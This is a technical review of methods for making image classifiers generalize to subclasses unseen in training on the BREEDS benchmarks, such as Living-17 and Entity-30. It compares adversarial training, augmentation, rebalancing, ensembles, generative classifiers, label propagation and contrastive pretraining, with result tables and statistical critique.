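Adversarial training alters each photograph slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and then trains the network on the altered version. It minimizes the average over the training photographs of

max L(x + δ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss on a photograph x, δ is the change to its colour values, ‖δ‖₂ is the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and ε is the strength of the method. To find a damaging δ, the procedure computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a step in that direction, and shortens δ if it is now longer than ε. Santurkar and colleagues took three such steps per photograph, at strengths of 0.5 and 1.

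These changes are tiny. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each value lies between 0 and 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the photograph moves each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Adversarial training makes features that such a change can reverse less useful, so the network has to learn more robust ones. If the fragile features are specific to the training subclasses, relying less on them could also help the network classify new subclasses.

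In half of the training images, random erasing hides a rectangle that covers between 2% and 33% of the image. This discourages a network from relying on a single part of an animal. For example, a network that separates dogs from wolves by their ears would sometimes have to classify images in which the ears are hidden.

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every colour value, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in this experiment. The noise hides fine detail, which should make the network rely more on larger patterns. On the same scale of 0 to 1, the total change has a length of about 78, more than 150 times the limit in the weaker version of adversarial training. But the noise is random, so it doesn't target the network's weak points as adversarial training does.

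Stylized images make colour and texture unreliable cues, so a network trained on them has to rely more on shape. This seems well suited to the polar bear problem. If black fur no longer goes with the label "bear" in training, the network should depend on it less in the test.

However, none of these methods adds a new subclass. For example, an image of a bloodhound with a hidden ear or painted fur still belongs to the bloodhound subclass. The methods can only change which features the network learns from the subclasses it already has, and those features may work better or worse on the target subclasses.

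### What happened to accuracy

Because adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training, Santurkar and colleagues used it only on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They used the other three methods on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The table gives the adversarial training results for ResNet-50. Each cell contains source accuracy and target accuracy in percent, followed by relative accuracy (target divided by source).

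| Task | Standard | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 → 62.5 (0.683) | 89.9 → 63.0 (0.701) | 89.7 → 61.2 (0.682) |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 → 51.2 (0.573) | 87.5 → 50.7 (0.580) | 86.6 → 51.0 (0.589) |
| Living-17 | 92.4 → 58.2 (0.630) | 90.8 → 56.0 (0.616) | 89.6 → 54.6 (0.610) |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 → 41.8 (0.475) | 88.2 → 42.6 (0.483) | 86.2 → 41.7 (0.484) |

The rise on Entity-13 from 0.683 to 0.701 is the largest gain in relative accuracy for any of the four methods on any task. About two thirds of that gain comes from more mistakes on the subclasses used in training. Source accuracy fell by 1.7 points, while target accuracy rose by only 0.5. If source accuracy had stayed at 91.5%, relative accuracy would have reached only 0.688.

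On Living-17, adversarial training lowered target and relative accuracy. At strength 0.5, target accuracy fell by 2.3 points for ResNet-50 and 2.4 points for ResNet-18, and it fell further at strength 1. ResNet-18's target accuracy also fell on the other three tasks.

The next table gives target accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 with the other methods, again with relative accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Standard | Random erasing | Gaussian noise | Stylized images |
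|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 61.5 (0.677) | 62.8 (0.690) | 47.9 (0.622) | 50.2 (0.653) |
| Entity-30 | 50.0 (0.569) | 50.0 (0.567) | 35.8 (0.483) | 37.7 (0.531) |
| Living-17 | 58.2 (0.633) | 59.6 (0.640) | 46.2 (0.576) | 44.0 (0.555) |
| Non-living-26 | 41.9 (0.475) | 43.2 (0.487) | 35.1 (0.450) | 30.6 (0.428) |

Random erasing is the only one of the four methods with almost no loss of source accuracy, and it raised ResNet-18's target accuracy by more than a percentage point on three tasks. For ResNet-34, it raised target accuracy on Living-17 and Non-living-26 but lowered it on the two Entity tasks. Across all eight comparisons, target accuracy rose by an average of about half a point.

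Training with Gaussian noise or stylized images lowered ResNet-18's target accuracy by 7 to 14 points. The largest loss for ResNet-34 was 15.6 points, with stylized images on Living-17. This counts against the idea that ignoring fur colour would help with polar bears. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks, especially on new subclasses. This is plausible for animals, since a polar bear's fur differs from a black bear's in colour but has a similar texture, and a network that has learned to ignore texture can't use that similarity.

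The settings may also have been poor, since Santurkar and colleagues did not search widely for good ones. They expect that a better level of Gaussian noise could match adversarial training. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about the settings they tested than about what noise can do in general.

### How much of this could be chance?

Random erasing raises accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 59.6%, which is 24 more correct answers out of 1,700. The 95% intervals extend 2.3 and 2.4 points on either side of the two accuracies, so the gain is well within the margin of error.

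Both networks faced the same photographs, so a photograph-by-photograph comparison could be more precise. If exactly one of the two networks is right on a fraction d of n photographs, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(d / n)

A gain of 1.4 points would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the two networks differed on less than about 8.5% of the photographs. Two separately trained networks that each get about 40% of the photographs wrong probably differ on more than that.

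These intervals cover only chance in the choice of test photographs. They leave out variation from retraining the network with different initial random weights or splitting the subclasses differently, either of which could matter. Santurkar and colleagues report one network for each combination of method, design and task, all on the published split, so the experiment does not measure either. In the ten-category experiment described earlier, swapping the training and test subclasses changed the accuracy drop by 13 points, far more than any gain in these tables.

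The large losses from Gaussian noise and stylized images are much harder to attribute to chance than the small gains. The losses appear in both networks and all four tasks, whereas the gains become losses on other tasks or networks.

### After retraining the last layer

Adversarial training looks better after last-layer retraining, which tests only the features. The table compares target accuracy (%) after retraining for standard training and adversarial training at strength 0.5.

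| Task | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, adversarial | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Entity-30 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| Living-17 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

ResNet-50 gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on every task. On Living-17, the adversarially trained version scored 2.3 points below the standard one before the last layer was retrained, and 1.3 points above it afterwards. Adversarial training apparently produced features that separated the unseen animals slightly better than standard features did, but the original last layer made worse use of them.

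ResNet-18 lost accuracy on every task, possibly because a smaller network has less capacity to learn features that are both robust and informative. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only two networks. None of ResNet-50's four gains is clearly larger than the combined margin of error, but their consistent direction is mild evidence of a real effect in that network.

The two methods that did badly also responded differently to retraining. On Living-17, training with Gaussian noise had lowered ResNet-18's target accuracy by 12.1 points, and retraining halved this deficit to 6.1. The deficit also shrank by about half on the two Entity tasks. Models trained on stylized images still trailed those with standard training by 10.6 to 12.6 points after retraining, about as much as before on every task except Living-17. Much of the harm from noise therefore seems to lie in the last layer,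 whereas stylized training seems to leave the network without features it needs.

### Rebalancing and attribute generalization

By 2023, researchers had developed many methods for training classifiers on data in which some groups are rare. Yang and colleagues compared 20 of them on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. One of the datasets was Living-17.

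They describe an image x as a combination of core features, which determine its label y, and attributes a, which vary within a label. For a bear, the core features are whatever all bears share, and the species can serve as the attribute. With some assumptions about how these parts relate, the probability of the label given the image splits into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

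The first factor measures how strongly the core features indicate the label. The second measures how much more common the attribute is with that label than in general, and a misleading background can distort the answer through this factor. The last factor is how common the label is.

In these terms, attribute generalization means that P(a | y, x_core) is zero in training for some attributes but positive in the test. In a hierarchy split, no training photograph of any class shows a polar bear, so for "polar bear" the numerator and denominator of the second factor are both zero in training. That factor therefore cannot be estimated from the training data, and the network has to rely on the core features. The formula assumes that core features exist and stay the same between training and test, but does not show how a network could find them.

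To test rebalancing, Yang and colleagues split each network into the layers that compute features and the final classifier. They trained each part either normally or with equal emphasis on each group, using classes as the groups where they had no finer labels. The table gives the change in accuracy from standard training, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets with each kind of shift.

| Kind of shift | Features rebalanced | Classifier rebalanced |
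|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlations | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Unequal attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unequal classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the classifier helped a great deal when the training data contained misleading correlations or too few examples of some classes, but on average it did not help when the test groups were absent from the training data.

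The main results table in the paper lists Living17 accuracies of 27.7% for standard training and 24.3% to 33.1% for the 16 other methods. According to the appendix, these are averages over all 17 superclasses, but they are easy to misread because the table gives worst-group accuracies for some of the other datasets. Worst-class accuracy, meaning accuracy on the superclass a model handles worst, was only 5.7% for standard training and 4.0% to 9.3% for the others, compared with 5.9% for random guessing.

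This selection covers the range of results, in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs:

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Minimizes average error | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 1.5 |
| Class reweighting | Gives smaller classes more weight | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 1.5 |
| LDAM | Demands a wider margin for smaller classes | 24.3 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 0.8 |
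| Just train twice | Retrains with more weight on images that an earlier model got wrong | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 2.2 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images and their labels | 29.8 ± 1.8 | 8.7 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to classes with larger errors | 31.1 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 1.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling | Draws every class equally often | 31.4 ± 0.6 | 6.7 ± 1.5 |
| ReWeightCRT | Retrains the last layer with class weights | 33.1 ± 0.1 | 9.3 ± 0.3 |

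Unlike the other methods in the table, ReWeightCRT replaces the last layer after the features are final. It does not use the target photographs that Santurkar and colleagues used for retraining. Its lead of 5.4 points shows that the average of −0.4 for rebalanced classifiers does not hold for every dataset. But its spread of 0.1 points is suspiciously small compared with 1.1 for standard training. The three runs probably reused the same features. If so, the spread leaves out most of the variation between networks.

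All the methods started from a much weaker network than the one in the original BREEDS experiment, where ResNet-50 scored 58.2% on the same task. Yang and colleagues used pretrained networks for their other image datasets but trained the Living17 networks from random weights, so pretraining had not exposed them to the target subclasses. They trained for 30,000 steps with 64 to 128 photographs each, or roughly 50 to 100 passes through the data, compared with 450 in the BREEDS experiment. They also used lower learning rates. These differences probably account for much of the 30-point gap in target accuracy. A method that fails to help a poorly trained network could still help a better one. Their tables do not include source accuracy for Living17, so relative accuracy cannot be computed.

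### Why reweighting cannot reach an unseen subclass

A short derivation explains why more weight is the wrong remedy here, however well the network trains. Give every subclass k a weight w_k, and write g(k) for its superclass. The weighted training loss of a network f on n photographs is

L_w(f) = −(1/n) Σ_k w_k Σ_{i: yᵢ = k} log f(g(k) | xᵢ)

The inner sum adds up the losses on all training photographs of subclass k. An unseen subclass has no training photographs, so its sum is zero and it adds nothing to the loss, whatever its weight w_k.

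If two networks assign the same probabilities to every source photograph, their losses are equal whatever the weights, even if only one of them recognizes polar bears. The common rule of weighting each group by one over its size cannot be applied to a subclass with no source photographs, because that would mean dividing by zero.

Reweighting the seen subclasses can still change what the network learns. For example, giving American black bears more weight than sloth bears might help the network recognize brown bears. But nothing in the source data indicates which training subclass most resembles the unseen ones, so any such gain would be luck.

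All 17 superclasses in Living17 have the same number of training photographs, so weighting classes by size gives each the same weight and leaves standard training unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested three methods that weight classes by size, and all three matched standard training to the first decimal place in both average and worst-class accuracy.

Class-balanced sampling should make little difference either, since ordinary sampling already draws these classes equally often on average. Yet it scored 3.7 points higher than standard training. Something other than balance must explain the gap, such as the order of the photographs or the settings the researchers chose from 16 random trials. Differences of three or four points between methods on this benchmark may therefore have little to do with the methods.

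### Training an ensemble of different rules

Another approach is to try to use more than one of the rules that fit the source photographs. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces a network's last layer with 15 small classifiers and averages their outputs.

Each small classifier has one prototype per class, which is a point in the space of features. It assigns a photograph x to classes according to how close the photograph's features h(x) are to each prototype:

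P(y | x) = exp(−D(h(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(h(x), p_k))

Here p_y is the prototype for class y, and D is a distance that compares only the directions of the two vectors. A photograph close to the "bear" prototype and far from the others gets a high probability of being a bear.

The method makes its fifteen classifiers differ in two ways, because identical copies would be no better than one. It trains them one after another and penalizes any new prototype that points in a similar direction to earlier prototypes for the same class. It also trains each classifier on a different random subset of the validation data, with equal numbers of images from each class. For Living17, the validation images come from the source subclasses, so this step does not require images of target subclasses such as polar bears.

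The classifiers are meant to rely on different features. A rule based on ear shape might call a papillon a wolf, while rules based on the muzzle or the coat might get it right, and the average could then favour "dog". This works only if enough of the rules also hold for the new subclass, and the method provides no way to check this in advance. To and colleagues acknowledge they have no formal explanation for why diversity helps.

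They report these results on Living17, with the spread over three runs:

| Network | Ordinary last layer (%) | Ensemble (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 48.0 ± 1.5 | 54.0 ± 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Longer training with stronger augmentation | 53.3 ± 0.9 | 63.0 ± 1.7 | 9.7 |

The stronger augmentation uses random crops and mirror images, which are routine in image classification. Together with longer training, it accounts for 5.3 of the 15 points between the lowest and highest results. The ensemble adds another 9.7 points, which is well outside the spread of the runs and larger than any gain from the methods that Yang and colleagues tested on this dataset.

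These numbers are hard to compare with the earlier ones, though. To and colleagues label them worst-group accuracy and take their data splits from Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Their results for basic training match the benchmark exactly on the other eight datasets. For Living17, however, they list 48.0%, whereas the benchmark reports an average accuracy of 27.7% and a worst-class accuracy of 5.7%. They give no Living17 results for the competing methods in the same table.

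They also describe their image networks as pretrained ResNet-50s. If that includes the Living-17 network, and if the pretraining used ImageNet-1K, the network had already been trained on the target subclasses. The 48.0% score does not show whether this happened. A ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights averaged 80.7% on Living-17 in the block-by-block retraining experiment, so 48.0% could plausibly be such a network's score on its worst superclass. It could also be the average for a network trained from random weights. The gain is good evidence that the ensemble improves on an ordinary last layer with the same features, but weaker evidence about how well it handles completely new subclasses.

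The ablations, which remove or vary one part of the method, offer some support for diversity as the cause. An ensemble of ordinary linear classifiers did markedly worse than the prototypes on Living17. On four other datasets, increasing the number of prototypes per class from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7% on average, and increasing it to 40 gave no further gain. The results depended noticeably on the method's settings on only one of three datasets, Living17.

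### Generative classifiers

The methods so far all train a network to predict a label from an image. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. It learns what images with each label look like, then picks the label under which a new image is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) P(y)

so when all labels are equally common, the best choice is the label with the highest P(x | y).

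Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and are used in many image generators. To classify a photograph, the procedure adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise given each possible label in turn. It repeats this with many noise samples and chooses the label with the lowest average error. For example, it labels a photograph of a polar bear "bear" rather than "dog" if the model predicts the noise better when given "bear".

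An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it has found any feature that separates the training classes. If ear shape is enough to tell the training dogs from the training wolves, the loss becomes small and further training teaches the classifier little about muzzles or tails. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about other features. Li and colleagues found that, on a dataset of internet comments, the learning signal from typical comments quickly vanished during training in the ordinary classifier but stayed strong in the generative one.

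They also tested the approach on Living-17 and Entity-30, training the diffusion models from scratch. On both tasks, the generative classifier had higher target accuracy than ordinary classifiers with the same source accuracy, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30. They plotted these results without listing the accuracies.

A network can have this property, called effective robustness, without having the highest target accuracy. For example, ResNet-18 on Entity-30 had a source accuracy of 71.0% and a target accuracy of 37.7% after stylized training, and 87.9% and 50.0% after standard training. A straight line between these two results predicts a target accuracy of about 44% at a source accuracy of 80%. A hypothetical generative classifier that scored 80% and 47% would be about three points above the line but still classify fewer target photographs correctly than the ResNet-18 with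 standard training.

Santurkar and colleagues trained the ordinary classifiers in this comparison, including those with robustness interventions, in 2020. The generative classifiers therefore differ from them in size, design and training procedure, as well as in what they learn to predict. Li and colleagues' standard diffusion model for images has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did not close the gap on other datasets, which makes size a less likely explanation, but they did not retrain larger ResNets on the BREEDS tasks.

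Their best-controlled comparison uses the internet comments, with the same network design and number of parameters for both classifiers. The generative classifier scored 61.4% on the worst group, against 35.7% for the ordinary one, although its average accuracy was lower (79.8% against 91.4%). This is strong evidence that the training objective matters. But the dataset contains examples of every group, so the comparison does not test generalization to groups missing from the training data.

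The approach also requires an amount of computation that Li and colleagues describe as impractically high at present. On their two-class datasets, they ran the diffusion model on 100 noise samples for each label. At that rate, classifying one photograph from Living-17, which has 17 classes, would take 1,700 runs of a large network, compared with a single run of a ResNet.

To find out when a generative classifier should outperform a non-generative one, the researchers built an artificial problem with two classes and numerical features. One core feature always indicated the class, with some random variation. A misleading feature agreed with the class 90% of the time, and 1,024 others were pure noise. A simple generative method put almost no weight on the misleading feature after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, a standard non-generative method, needed thousands. When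 the researchers increased the standard deviation of the core feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and unusual examples.

The generative method apparently favours the features that vary least within a class, which may be the wrong ones in a hierarchy split. Both training breeds of "dog" in Living-17 have drooping ears, so the source contains no exceptions, like the 10% in the artificial problem, from which a classifier could learn that ear shape is unreliable. A generative classifier trained on those photographs would still learn that dogs have drooping ears. Its advantage would be that it also learned about the rest of the dog, so a papillon's ears would be only one piece of evidence among many.

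## Which methods close more of the gap, and what extra information do they use?

The methods that have most improved accuracy on the target subclasses in BREEDS use information that standard training lacks, usually unlabelled photographs of those subclasses. One combination of methods using such photographs raised accuracy on Living-17 from 60.3% to 82.2%.

Under Su and colleagues' definition, polar bears are no longer unseen once a network has trained on photographs of them, even if the photographs weren't labeled as bears. The network's score therefore measures how well it adapts to a new subclass once pictures are available, rather than how well it classifies the first photograph of a species. Adapting to a new subclass is a realistic problem in wildlife monitoring, where automatic cameras can collect thousands of photographs of a species before anyone labels them.

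### Broader labels for the source photographs

In *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained networks on labels from several levels of the class hierarchy instead of one. For example, a photograph of a bloodhound could be labeled as both a mammal and a dog. The hierarchy already contains these extra labels, so they don't have to be collected. Training on them improved accuracy on subpopulation shift benchmarks by up to 3%.

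This method needs no photographs of the target subclasses, so they remain unseen during training. The small gain makes sense, because the extra labels don't resolve the main ambiguity. Dogs, wolves and foxes are all mammals, so the label "mammal" doesn't help a network choose between them.

### Label propagation

Label propagation passes labels from labelled photographs to similar unlabelled ones. If a brown bear resembles a sloth bear, it can take the label "bear", and a polar bear that resembles the brown bear can then take the label from it. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, worked out conditions under which this succeeds and tested a version of it on Entity-30:

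1. Start with a ResNet-50 that has already learned features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs.
2. Train it on the labelled source photographs for 30 passes.
3. Make a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled target photograph. If the network gives some superclass a probability of at least 95% on the light copy, treat that superclass as the label.
4. Train the network to predict the same label for the heavily altered copy, while it continues to train on the source.
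5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for another 30 passes. As the network changes, so do the labels it assigns.

Steps 3 to 5 are FixMatch, a method other researchers had designed for labelled and unlabelled photographs that show the same kinds of things. Cai and colleagues compared it with two methods, DANN and MDD, which are meant to make the network's features for source and target photographs indistinguishable.

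| Training | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.3 |
| DANN | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 61.0 ± 4.6 |
| MDD | 92.7 ± 0.5 | 64.0 ± 0.3 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 72.6 ± 0.5 |

FixMatch cut the accuracy drop from 35 points to 18 and lowered source accuracy by one point. About four points of the target gain came from an addition that pushes the network's predictions towards the same mix of classes as the labelled data. Without it, target accuracy was 68.5%. The addition suits Entity-30, where every superclass has about the same number of photographs in the source and the target. It could do harm if most of the target photographs showed one class, such as bears.

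All four networks in the table started from features learned without labels on the whole ImageNet training set, so even the "source only" network had trained on images of the target subclasses.

### When do labels spread correctly?

The theory divides the photographs into groups. Each group has a source part and a target part with the same correct label, such as black bears and brown bears. Two photographs in a group are neighbours if they have an altered copy in common. For a set A of photographs, let N(A) be A together with all its neighbours, and let P(A) be its share of the group. The expansion assumption requires a number c greater than 1 such that, for every A containing at most half of the group,

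P(N(A)) ≥ min(c × P(A), 1)

The assumption rules out isolated subsets of a class. For example, a set A of polar bears with no neighbours among the other bears would violate it, because N(A) would equal A.

Suppose a classifier calls most of the group "bear" but consistently calls a minority A "dog", even when someone alters the photographs. Any neighbour of A outside A shares an altered copy with a photograph called "dog", so the classifier must give inconsistent answers on that neighbour and its copies. If it is inconsistent on at most a fraction μ of the group, then c × P(A) − P(A) ≤ μ, and so

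P(A) ≤ μ / (c − 1)

With c = 1.5 and μ = 1%, the minority can be at most 2% of the group. Nearly the whole group gets one label, and the labelled source part determines which label it is.

The full theorem bounds the target error by

max((c + 1) / (c − 1), 3) × 8rμ / γ

Here γ is the smallest margin by which the initial classifier favours the correct class within any source part. The number r is the largest ratio of a group's share of the target to its share of the source, and μ is now measured for the correct classifier on all the photographs. With c = 1.5, r = 1 and γ = 0.8, the bound is 5% if μ is 0.1%, but a useless 50% if μ is 1%. The formula does not include the initial classifier's accuracy on the target, so the bound can hold even if that classifier gets every target photograph wrong.

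The weak point is that real subclasses may not satisfy the expansion assumption. A shovel and a padlock are both "tools" in Entity-30, but few alterations of a photograph would make one resemble the other. Cai and colleagues therefore look for neighbours among the learned features instead of the pixels. They expect subclasses of one superclass to cluster there, but do not report c for Entity-30. The increase to 72.6% is good evidence that the method works, but it supports this explanation less strongly.

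### Contrastive pretraining on source and target together

Contrastive pretraining trains the network on the unlabelled photographs before it sees any labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and distorting its colours. The network learns to produce similar features for two copies of the same photograph and different features for copies of different photographs. Developers then train it on the labelled source photographs in the usual way.

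*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can link subclasses that look quite different. Some crops keep only 8% of a photograph, and some alterations remove its colour. A grey patch of fur could come from a black bear or a polar bear, so altered copies of their photographs can look alike.

Their worked example uses sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies. The same calculation works with an American black bear and a bloodhound as the source and a polar bear and a Great Pyrenees as the target. The probabilities here are invented, and each is the chance that altering one image gives something that matches another.

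| Image compared with the black bear | Probability | Link strength |
|---|---|---|
| Black bear (itself) | 0.60 | 0.106 |
| Polar bear (same class, other side of the split) | 0.20 | 0.064 |
| Bloodhound (other class, same side) | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| Great Pyrenees (other class, other side) | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The link strength is the chance that two altered copies of one randomly chosen original match the two images. For the black bear and the polar bear, the original could be any of the four images, which gives

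(0.60 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.15) / 4 = 0.064

For one version of the contrastive loss, the best features are those that reproduce the table of all such links as closely as possible. With three features per image, one of them comes out the same for every image. The other two, up to a common scale, are:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black bear (source) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
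| Bloodhound (source) | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| Polar bear (target) | −0.25 | 0.30 |
| Great Pyrenees (target) | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Feature 1 separates source from target, and feature 2 separates bears from dogs. A classifier trained on the black bear and the bloodhound can't use feature 1 to tell them apart, because both have the same value. It relies on feature 2, so it labels the polar bear and the Great Pyrenees correctly even though it had no labels for either.

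If we swap the probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, so that an altered black bear matches a Great Pyrenees more often than a polar bear, the second feature changes sign on the target and the same classifier gets both target images wrong. Contrastive pretraining works in this example because changing both the class and the side of the split is less likely than changing either one alone. The two bears don't have to be linked more strongly than the polar bear and the Great Pyrenees are, which helps when a new subclass looks rather like another class.

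To test whether real photographs behave this way, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered images from two groups and used the error rate as a rough measure of how much the groups overlap. On Living-17, the error was 36.6% for source and target groups of the same superclass, 21.4% for different superclasses on the same side of the split, and 19.6% when both the superclass and the side differed. The last two figures are close, as expected, because a random split gives the target subclasses no shared appearance.

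They also tested the links by removing some of them. On four Living-17 superclasses, they pretrained networks without the images that were hardest to assign to source or target, since these are the most likely to connect the two. Target accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of images at random.

### How contrastive pretraining compares with its rivals

Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from random weights on two BREEDS tasks. SENTRY, a rival method, also trains the network on its own predictions for target photographs. The table gives target accuracy in percent after a fixed number of training passes.

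| Method | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| Standard training, strong alterations | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| DANN, strong alterations | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| SENTRY | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 75.1 | 62.0 |

Whether SENTRY beats contrastive pretraining depends on which version of SENTRY is kept, because its accuracy varied during training. Contrastive pretraining looks as good on one task and clearly better on the other, but when the researchers kept the SENTRY version with the best source accuracy, which needs no target labels, it scored 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, ahead of contrastive pretraining on both. With less training beforehand, SENTRY scored only 60.7% and 54.7%. The researchers also chose settings for SENTRY and DANN by accuracy on the target test set, an advantage that contrastive pretraining did not have. The main attraction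 of contrastive pretraining is that it gave good results with little tuning.

DANN may perform worse because it trains a network to make the source and target data look alike as a whole, which the network could do by matching target dogs with source wolves. Shen and colleagues proved that in one artificial problem, a solution can satisfy DANN's objective perfectly and still misclassify a third of the target data.

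### A better last layer on the same features

Contrastive features can contain more than an ordinary last layer gets out of them. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, pretrained a ResNet-50 on source and target photographs together and froze its features. They then compared an ordinary last layer, trained on the source labels, with one that they calculated directly. In its simplest form, the calculated layer averages the features of each superclass's source photographs into a vector bₖ and assigns a photograph x to the class with the highest value of

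h(x) · Σᵗ⁻¹bₖ

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary together over all the unlabelled photographs. With t = 1, Σ drops out and the classifier depends only on the class averages. With t = 2, the classifier puts more weight on directions in which the features vary a lot.

| Last layer | Living-17 target accuracy (%) | Entity-30 target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class averages (t = 1) | 67.4 | 62.3 |
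| Class averages with Σ (t = 2) | 72.0 | 65.1 |

All three rows use the same pretrained features, so the gains of 17 and 19 points come entirely from the last layer and don't measure the benefit of contrastive pretraining. Class averages did worse than the ordinary layer on the source but much better on the target, so a developer choosing by source accuracy would have picked the wrong one. These results fit the earlier finding that much of the failure on BREEDS comes from how the last layer uses its features.

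HaoChen and colleagues explain the role of t using a random walk between linked photographs. In a simplified case, a photograph's score for "bear" is roughly the chance that a walk of t steps from it ends at a source bear. Longer walks reduce the distortion from representing all the links with a limited number of features, but if a walk is too long, where it ends depends little on where it began. In the four-image example, a walk from the polar bear is more than twice as likely to reach the black bear as the bloodhound after one step (0.255 against 0.12), but the chances are much closer after two steps (0.265 against 0.204).

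Their theory needs only weak links between subclasses of the same superclass. If at most 1% of any photograph's links lead outside its own subclass, the links from a target subclass to its own superclass in the source need to make up only 0.08% of the total. They must also be at least eight times as strong as the links to any other source class. The error guarantee is useful only when the links are somewhat stronger than this minimum.

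### Combining the two approaches

Label propagation and contrastive pretraining use the same unlabelled photographs at different stages, so a developer can combine them. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) tests the combination on all four BREEDS tasks. Self-training means methods, such as FixMatch, in which a network learns from its own predictions.

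They trained ResNet-18s from random weights, so no pretraining had exposed the networks to the target subclasses. They chose settings by source accuracy. They held back a fifth of the target photographs for testing, so the networks had seen other photographs of the same subclasses but not the test photographs themselves. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

| Method | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 |
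|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 68.3 | 55.8 | 60.3 | 45.5 |
| Self-training | 77.9 | 66.4 | 71.3 | 56.8 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 76.6 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| Both | 81.8 | 72.0 | 82.2 | 62.2 |

Under shift, self-training and contrastive pretraining each gained between 8 and 14 points alone, and combining them added another 4 to 8 points over the better of the two. Garg and colleagues repeated the experiment with no shift, using labels for a tenth of the source photographs and testing on the source. In that setting, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy on Living-17 only from 91.2% to 92.0%.

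To see why the methods complement each other under a shift, the researchers froze each network's features and trained two new last layers, one with source labels and one with target labels. The target-trained layer's accuracy on the target measures how well the features could work there. Averaged over eight datasets, contrastive pretraining raised this accuracy by about 14 points. Self-training barely changed it but brought the source-trained layer's accuracy closer to it. So contrastive pretraining mainly improves the features, while self-training mainly improves how the last layer uses them.

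An artificial problem shows why the order of contrastive pretraining and self-training matters. The data had a few features that indicated the class in both the source and the target, and 20 misleading ones that matched the class perfectly in the source but were random in the target. A network trained the standard way relied on the misleading features and scored close to chance on the target. Self-training from that starting point lowered accuracy slightly, because the network was training on its own wrong predictions. Contrastive pretraining gave more weight to the reliable features. Enough of the first predictions were then correct for self-training to remove most of the remaining errors.

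For hierarchy splits, this suggests that self-training will help least where the initial predictions are worst. If a network confidently classifies most papillons as wolves, further training on those labels will reinforce the mistake.

### How much of the gain depends on target photographs?

Contrastive pretraining also changes the training objective, so it might help even without target photographs. Shen et al. and Garg et al. both tested this by pretraining on different sets of images. The fourth row does not apply to Garg et al.'s study.

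| Pretraining images | Living-17, Shen (%) | Entity-30, Shen (%) | Living-17, Garg (%) | Entity-30, Garg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 52.5 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| Source only | 62.7 | 52.3 | 67.3 | 58.5 |
| Source and target | 75.1 | 62.0 | 74.1 | 66.6 |
| Target only | 70.4 | 60.3 | – | – |

In the first study, pretraining on the source alone gave no benefit over standard training with strong alterations. In the second, it helped, accounting for about half of the total gain on Living-17 and a quarter on Entity-30. The studies used different network sizes and settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In both studies, about half or more of the improvement disappeared without the target photographs.

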